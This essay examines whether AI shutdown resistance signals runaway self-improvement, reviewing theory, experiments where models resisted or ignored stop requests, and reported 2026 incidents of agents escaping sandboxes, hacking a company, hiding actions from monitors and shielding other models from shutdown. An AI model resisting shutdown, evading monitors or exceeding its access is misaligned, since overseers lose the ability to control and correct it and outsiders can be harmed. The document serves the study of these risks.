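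To find out whether a goal had been inherited, researchers would need to run both the old and new models and search the data that connects them. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the attack, and their investigation did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data after serious incidents.

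## Would resistance to shutdown be a sign of runaway self-improvement?

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which a system prevents or delays its own shutdown. It can occur without runaway self-improvement. Theory predicts it in systems with ordinary goals, and researchers have found it in models that were solving maths problems, not building better AI. People still often take it as a sign of runaway AI, because a machine that resists its off switch seems to have a purpose of its own.

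### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is self-protection. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives his shortest version of the argument. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

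Staying on is an instrumental goal because it helps a robot achieve almost any other goal, such as playing chess, fetching coffee or curing a disease. A robot could therefore resist shutdown without fearing death or valuing its own existence.

Omohundro's drives also include self-improvement, so single-minded pursuit of a goal could lead a system both to resist shutdown and to improve itself. But interfering with a shutdown in a simple test takes far less skill than designing a better AI system, so resistance could appear long before a system could improve itself much.

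Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent's reason to stay on may not be its strongest reason. Suppose a household robot has two goals: cleaning the kitchen and doing what its owner asks. If the owner tells it to switch off halfway through cleaning, the first goal gives it a reason to stay on and the second gives it a reason to switch off. What the robot does depends on how much weight each goal has, which the argument for resistance doesn't specify. This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but Omohundro allowed for it when he said that designers could counteract the drives.

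### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument into mathematics. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. The theorems concern optimal agents, which always make the best possible choices for their reward function. The main result on shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so the only states that matter are those where it ends up.

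Suppose the agent can end up in any of four states and stay there forever, and one of them is shutdown. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of these, and an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18. With 1,000 possible end states, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one in 1,000 assignments.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, shuffling which state gets which reward, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour staying on. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Optimal players therefore tend to avoid dying under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

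The theorems are correct, but there are good reasons not to treat them as a prediction. Counting shuffles treats every assignment of rewards as equally likely, but companies choose rewards deliberately and can reward a model for stopping when asked. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also point out that trained agents are rarely optimal and usually can't observe everything relevant about their surroundings. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

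Turner later became much more critical. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours" on such theorems because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. Training uses reward to adjust a model's weights, but the trained model doesn't necessarily pursue reward. If it doesn't, a theorem about the best way to maximise a reward function may be of little use for predicting how the model behaves.

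Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the idea to trained agents in 2023. As Thorstad explains their argument, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. In a situation unlike any in training, each learned function that favours shutdown then has an equally likely counterpart in which the rewards for shutdown and some other state are swapped. With enough other states, functions that favour staying on greatly outnumber those that favour shutdown.

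Thorstad replies that training does affect what models do in new situations. A model that has learned not to help people steal cars will probably refuse to help steal a boat, even if its training never mentioned boats. He is probably right about today's language models, which often apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. But models don't always do this as developers intended, as with the agent that kept going to the coin's old location after researchers moved the coin.

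### The off-switch game

The theorems treat shutdown as just another state, but a person who reaches for the switch may know something the machine doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure whether the person would like the result of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

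Suppose that the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If the person never makes mistakes, they will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 6:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

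So the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does better whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad.

People do make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate $e$, they will block some good actions and allow some bad ones, so the value of deferring falls:

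$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.4 \times (-10) \times e = 6 - 10e$$

At an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is worth 5, still much better than acting at once. At 40 percent, it is worth 2, which is no better than acting at once. Above that, the robot does better by bypassing the person.

The limit depends on how confident the robot is. In this example, deferring pays only if the person errs less often than the robot expects its action to be bad:

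| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer on important decisions. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off because it is clear what the car should do and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

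The game suggests that AI systems would be safer if they were kept uncertain about what people want. But it assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person. A robot that had learned to maximise its test scores would have no reason to treat the person's decision as useful information about its goal.

Self-improvement could also weaken a system's incentive to defer to people. Each new system might be more confident about what people want, while people might get worse at judging its plans as they became more complicated. This would do little harm if the system were right, but a system that was confidently wrong would have the least reason to leave the off switch alone when people most needed to use it.

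### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators see as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, a corrigible agent should:

1. tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
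3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
4. preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

The fourth condition is the most relevant to self-improvement. An agent could allow its own shutdown but build a successor that doesn't, and people would lose control one generation later.

Soares and colleagues tried to write a goal that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button, but wouldn't otherwise affect its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could do was make the agent indifferent between disabling the button and shutting itself down. An indifferent agent has no reason to break its shutdown button, but also no reason to repair it, so it doesn't meet the third condition. The abstract of Soares and colleagues' paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), says that none of the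 proposals had yet met all of the requirements and calls the problem "wide-open".

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends making shutdown the agent's goal, and argues that an agent that learned to escape human control would then just turn itself off. Soares and colleagues had worried that an agent with this goal would manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by threatening to cause harm. The paper answers that this problem is not so serious.

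In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

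Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 10 if it stays on and 4 if it shuts down. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would raise the expected value to 9.4. The agent would therefore interfere with the button as long as the effort of doing so lowered its expected value by less than 2.4. If it expected more from shutting down than from staying on, it would have a reason to get the button pressed instead. It would leave the button alone only if it valued both outcomes equally.

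According to the abstract of an earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the shutdown button. A patient agent gives more weight to what it could achieve later, so it has more to lose from shutdown. This matters because AI companies want agents that can work towards distant results.

Most of Thornley's conditions concern consistency. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Thorstad accepts these for the sake of argument but questions another condition, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not the interference itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes might object to ignoring a request even if the results were otherwise the same. The request could also change what the agent expects. In the example above, a warning from its operators might lower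 the value of staying on from 10 to 2, and the agent would then prefer to shut down.

Thorstad's reply works for an agent that already cares about what people want. Thornley's theorem remains a problem for agents that don't, and companies can't yet reliably tell which kind they have built. The theorem shows that competence alone doesn't make an agent corrigible, though it doesn't predict how often real models will resist shutdown.

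One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose at random between a short and a long run, and to collect as many coins as they could in whichever they chose. Thorstad points out that such an agent would often choose a short run worth one coin over a long run worth a thousand. Companies may be reluctant to accept that loss of performance, especially if they doubt that their models would resist shutdown.

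### Palisade Research's tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown resistance. It gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

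According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction.

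Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives very different figures for Grok 4, reporting that its resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter instructions. The difference may arise because Palisade varied both the placement and the wording of the instructions, but neither account confirms this. Grok 4's results are therefore weak evidence for any claim about how well clear instructions work.

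Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm. Most of the thirteen models always or nearly always complied once they were told to, and he thinks their results could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Were the instructions just unclear?

The Google DeepMind interpretability team thought the models might not have known which instruction to follow, because the user had asked them to finish the maths problems and shutting down would prevent that. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) tested this explanation with a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions.

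| Instructions | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Compliance comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

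The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. Gemini's 7 percent therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was also confused about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This question came up in 33 percent of its failures to comply in the original test. With the advance warning, it failed less often, but the question came up in 89 percent of the failures. A model that takes the task to be a puzzle may treat a shutdown message as an obstacle it is meant to overcome.

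Palisade answered that this explanation wasn't enough. Live Science reports that Palisade considered both unclear instructions and survival behaviour but said these "can't be the whole explanation". Its own clarified instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own experiment and found it less effective than theirs. They took this as further evidence that small changes in wording matter a lot, but accepted that the models might still have a mild preference for staying on.

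The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda present strong evidence against an innate survival drive in this experiment, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much like his chess robot. A commenter on their post makes this point and argues that the models pursued instrumental goals until a clear instruction outweighed them.

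The experiment suggests that the goal came from the prompt. That makes the behaviour easier to correct, because changing a prompt is much easier than removing a goal that the model brings to every task. Unclear instructions explain the result of an Anthropic experiment less well. Most models in that experiment took harmful action to avoid replacement even when nobody had given them a goal and the replacement had the same goals as they did. Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the test.

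### Newer models

Later results also depend heavily on the situation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind finding that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals, which businesses' prompts rarely do. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't use such language either, but Gemini 3 Flash still prevented the shutdown of another model in 99.7 percent of trials if the two had a history of working well together. Protecting another model is different from self-preservation, but it could matter in a company where many AI systems work together and help to monitor each other.

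In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Elliott Thornley, tested seven newer models on a much wider range of tasks. At different points in recordings of agents at work, they inserted a request to stop and noted what each model did next. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and AI agents.

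The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request to stop came from an authorised operator. This makes the results easier to interpret, because an agent should ignore such a request from a stranger. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without signatures. In some of them, they hid a fake request in the data the agent was reading, so the right response was to keep working.

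| Model | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, with signatures | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, without signatures | Failed to stop on SWE-chat, with signatures | Wrongly stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
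| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests to stop on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored almost all the fake ones. It stopped every time when the requests were signed. Much of its apparent resistance was therefore probably caution about where the request came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, usually obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for most of the fake ones.

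Caution doesn't explain all of the failures. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of them came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When one order to stop mentioned that Kimi K3's budget was running out, the model decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget was gone.

Failing to stop is also much milder than fighting a shutdown. In 77 percent of the failures in the tests without signatures, the agent carried on with its task without refusing the request. Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded to a request, so their results don't show whether it would have tried to defeat a shutdown that didn't depend on its cooperation.

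A model that does well on such tests can still do a lot of damage before anyone orders it to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in more than 99 percent of tests with signatures, yet it took part in the Hugging Face break-in, during which nobody told the agents to stop.

### What resistance would and wouldn't show

Shutdown resistance would be a sign of runaway self-improvement if it were more common when self-improvement is running away than when it isn't, but there is no evidence that it is. The models in Palisade's experiment were solving maths problems and had no way to improve themselves. In the newer tests, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, failed to stop most often, but that isn't evidence that it was closer to runaway self-improvement than GPT-5.6 Sol.

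Runaway self-improvement could also happen without any resistance, because AI systems that always stopped on request could keep speeding up their own improvement as long as nobody asked them to stop. Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in pace by the time Biyani and colleagues published their results, yet Claude Fable 5 almost always stopped when it could verify the request. The systems Anthropic uses internally may behave differently, but AI research can speed up even if public models don't resist shutdown.

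Resistance to shutdown is more relevant to loss of control than to runaway self-improvement, because people rely partly on a system's cooperation to control it, and resistance makes that cooperation less dependable. How strongly it suggests loss of control depends on the circumstances. A model that ignores an unsigned shutdown request in the middle of a task may only be cautious. It would be much more worrying if a model knew the request was genuine, had no unfinished work, and still took active steps to stay on in many different settings. Even then, people would have lost control only if those steps worked and there was no other way to stop the model.

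Passing a shutdown test also doesn't show what kind of successor a model would build. In Hao and Ho's experiment, some versions often preferred a continuation of themselves to a system that followed the operator. Companies could have each new model train a small successor under close supervision, then run shutdown tests on both.

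## Does the ability to switch a system off rule it out?

If every AI system at a company stopped as soon as its operators asked, some people would say that self-improvement there could not be runaway, however fast the models improved. Whether they are right depends mainly on what they mean by "runaway", but also on what it takes to stop a system in practice, which is much more than a switch.

### The case that it does

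In everyday English, a runaway train is one that nobody can stop, and a fast train with working brakes doesn't qualify. By the same reasoning, a company that can end its research at any moment doesn't have a runaway process, because each new round of improvement happens only if people allow it. The process also needs electricity and chips, and it ends when people withdraw them.

*AI as Normal Technology* presents a broader version of this view. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and predicts that people and organisations will keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced than today. A growing share of people's work would then be controlling AI. If that is right, a fast loop runs because managers choose to run it, and calling it "runaway" could push governments into drastic measures that do more harm than good.

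The ability to switch a system off rules out loss of control, provided that people really can stop the process, but it doesn't rule out runaway growth.

### Growth with a working switch

The ability to switch a system off doesn't rule out runaway self-improvement, because growth can sustain itself even when someone is able to stop it. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. When operators raise the power, they let each generation of splits be slightly larger than the last, so the reaction grows by itself, though they can still stop it by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. A reactor's power normally grows at a steady percentage rate, so this isn't runaway growth in the strict sense, but the same reasoning applies to growth that accelerates. The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use has no term for an off switch, so if $r$ is above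 1 and nobody presses the switch, progress accelerates just as it would without one.

Reactors also show that an off switch that works when growth is slow may be useless when growth is faster. Operators can control a reactor partly because a small share of the neutrons appear seconds late, which slows the growth enough for people and machinery to respond. If the reaction could grow without those late neutrons, the power could multiply in a fraction of a second, and the rods would move too slowly to stop it.

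In a BBC radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing imagined that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. In other words, he didn't expect a power switch to prevent machines from overtaking people. Somebody would also have to recognise the strategic moments, which may be harder than turning off the power.

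### Four combinations

Runaway growth can be present or absent, and so can loss of control, which gives four possible situations.

| | People can stop it | People can't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **No runaway growth** | AlphaEvolve cuts the training time of language models by 1 percent, and Google DeepMind can end the project whenever it likes | A program of fixed ability spreads across the internet faster than anyone can remove it |
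| **Runaway growth** | An automated laboratory makes each advance sooner than the last on a fixed stock of chips, and its staff can halt all the work | The laboratory's systems have copied themselves to computers elsewhere, where they keep improving at an accelerating rate |

The argument from the off switch overlooks the laboratory whose staff can halt the work.

The public evidence from 2026 mostly fits fast progress that people can still stop. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic isn't enough to show runaway growth, and the company can still delay its own training. The July break-in at Hugging Face came closer to a loss of control, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were carrying out the attack and so could not decide to stop it.

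In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People would clearly have lost control of such a swarm, even if its agents never got better at building AI.

### What it takes to stop a system

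An operator can end a process at will only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing in time | People learn of the problem while a stop would still help | Unannounced tests in which agents break the rules and the company times how long the alarm takes |
| Authority to act | Somebody who is available has the right to order a stop | Rules that name this person, and cases in which they stopped valuable work without waiting for approval |
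| Technical means | The order takes effect whether or not the system cooperates | Full-scale drills with agents that try to keep running |
| Reach | The stop covers every copy, and every developer who could carry on | A complete list of running copies, and agreements that outsiders can verify |
| Willingness to bear the cost | The people in charge accept the loss of time, money and market position | Stops that lasted even after they became expensive |

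If any one of these fails, the process can continue. Most tests of shutdown resistance measure whether the model cooperates, but a company with a reliable technical way to switch the model off wouldn't need its cooperation.

### Nine days in July

The Hugging Face attack tested whether OpenAI would notice a problem in time, and OpenAI did badly. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by the Reuters journalists Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, gives a timeline based on people familiar with the investigation and on Hugging Face's co-founder. The first attempt to escape OpenAI's test environment came around 9 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised that its own technology was responsible only after Hugging Face published a post about the attack on 16 July. The two companies first discussed the attack around 20 July, about nine days after the break-in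 began. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not describe them.

The break-in was over before OpenAI had a reason to switch the system off, so even a perfect off switch would not have stopped it.

AI systems change little in nine days at today's pace of progress. But at the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' worked example, nine days would bring about three months of progress at the present rate. If software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, as in their example, it would increase to about 1.6 times its starting level between the start of the attack and the time the company traced it. The company would have to trace the attack within 22 hours to limit progress during that time to what now takes nine days.

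Detection might speed up too, since AI systems can read logs much faster than people. Chan and colleagues think that attacks and defences could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, but that human organisations may still slow the defenders down. The delay in July seems to have been partly organisational, since somebody had to connect a break-in at one company with a test at another.

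Satter and colleagues also report earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had become disconnected in some earlier tests. The journalists could not establish whether either was linked to the attack, but a company that investigated such signs quickly would have a better chance of stopping the next attack.

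It isn't clear how much better the companies have become at noticing since July. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, but investigators could easily miss a serious case among so many.

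Runaway growth would probably take longer to notice than a break-in. The acceleration at Anthropic began in late 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate until November 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused work on its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models. Pausing internal use matters for the feedback loop because models can still do research when nobody is training them.

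But OpenAI didn't switch everything off. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

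The pause is good evidence that OpenAI had the authority to halt some of its most valuable work. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had the technical means to stop a model that resisted, because nobody has reported that the paused models tried to keep running. The security tests suggest that, before the repairs, an agent that tried to escape might have succeeded. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more capable agent might be able to use a difficult one.

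By contrast, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

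Delaying a training run doesn't necessarily stop the loop. If Anthropic's researchers and models keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, the run will start with better methods than it would have had in November. Software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months gains about 24 percent in six weeks. The delay may therefore set the company back by less than six weeks, though it could still make the next model safer by giving staff more time to prepare.

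Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and on what terms to resume. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with companies and data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. This would cost less than shutting down a whole data centre, because its chips may also serve customers outside AI research. The plans would have to be ready in advance, since progress during an explosion would be faster than normal policymaking.

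### Other copies and other developers

OpenAI's pause did not apply to other developers. METR's staff were working at Anthropic throughout those 11 days, and they concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. A researcher who saw only OpenAI's idle training runs would have misjudged the industry.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), Anthropic said in June that one laboratory could easily pause on its own, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. The company offered to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. Verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Inspection systems for nuclear weapons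 took decades to build.

A company also can't switch off systems running on other people's computers. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap stayed the same, a company that stopped today would see models as capable as its own in public circulation about four months later, and there would be no way to switch off every computer that held a copy. They also warn that more capable systems might escape and keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure. They suggest running some tests of research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that the weights can't leak.

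Governments could extend a pause to all developers, but the two that matter most, the US and China, have so far shown little interest. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each country notice problems sooner, but it wouldn't let either stop the other's training runs.

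### The cost of stopping alone

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If progress were ten times as fast, a rival that carried on could make as much progress in those six weeks as it would in about 14 months at today's rate. That is longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. Faster progress would therefore make stopping more valuable, but also harder for a company to do alone.

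A joint pause would become more valuable for the same reason. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, an 11-day pause by every developer would delay as much progress as a 110-day pause would now, and no developer would fall behind the others.

Neither pause in 2026 was a hard test of whether a company is willing to stop. OpenAI had an obvious fault to repair and resumed work in under two weeks. Anthropic chose when to pause, and investors didn't punish it. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can have many causes. Staying paused while a competitor released a better model would be a much stronger test.

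Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would find out if he was wrong. This criticism seems fair, because a company can keep a promise to stop only if it notices when the time has come, and the events of July suggest that a company can miss it.

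### Amodei's call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asks companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety can keep up. He says this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His reasons are the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about deception or loss of control. Now that researchers can study those problems directly, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

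Some critics think Anthropic's call for a slowdown is much too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Others suspect the call is marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's own acceleration gives these sceptics some support, but the company later delayed a training run, so the call has led to at least some action.

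Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research itself is unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, pacing could make it harder for outsiders to notice that models are still speeding up research inside the companies.

Slowing down could also delay cures for diseases and other large benefits, as Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They still recommend that the United States prepare in case it needs to slow automated AI research, starting with measures that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support the development of tools for this. Building the ability to stop is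 easier to defend than stopping now, because it doesn't require agreement on how close runaway growth is.

Of the proposals, the speed limit in Amodei's second essay would affect the loop most directly. Common Dreams describes it as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. With this minimum time between generations, there could be only four to six rounds of improvement a year even if everything else were instantaneous, which would rule out the vertical asymptote that Ord analyses. Growth could still accelerate if each round brought a larger gain than the last, but people would have at least two months to examine each model before it helped to build the next.

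The limit would work only if somebody could check that companies were obeying it. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see which model wrote a piece of training code may be unable to tell whether a company has kept to the waiting period.

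### After a successful shutdown

When a company orders a system to stop and it stays stopped, this shows that people could, at that moment, control the copies they knew about. There may still have been copies they didn't know about, and they might not have acted in time if the problem had been harder to see.

It also doesn't show that growth wasn't running away. In the growth equation, a pause leaves software quality, $A$, unchanged. The company keeps its algorithms and trained models, so growth resumes at the same rate as before. An 11-day pause delays everything after it by 11 days. A pause could help measure the loop if a company withdrew only its AI systems from research and kept its staff and compute at work, but neither company designed its pause for this purpose.

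The next system may also be harder to stop than the last. It might find gaps in its isolation that earlier models missed, or recognise a drill and behave well until it ends. Stopping it may also be more disruptive if staff and customers have come to depend on it.

A successful shutdown therefore becomes less informative with every new model. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, a shutdown drill from five weeks ago would have tested systems that were behind by about a year's progress at today's pace. A company that relied on its off switch would need to test it on each new system before that system started work on its successor.
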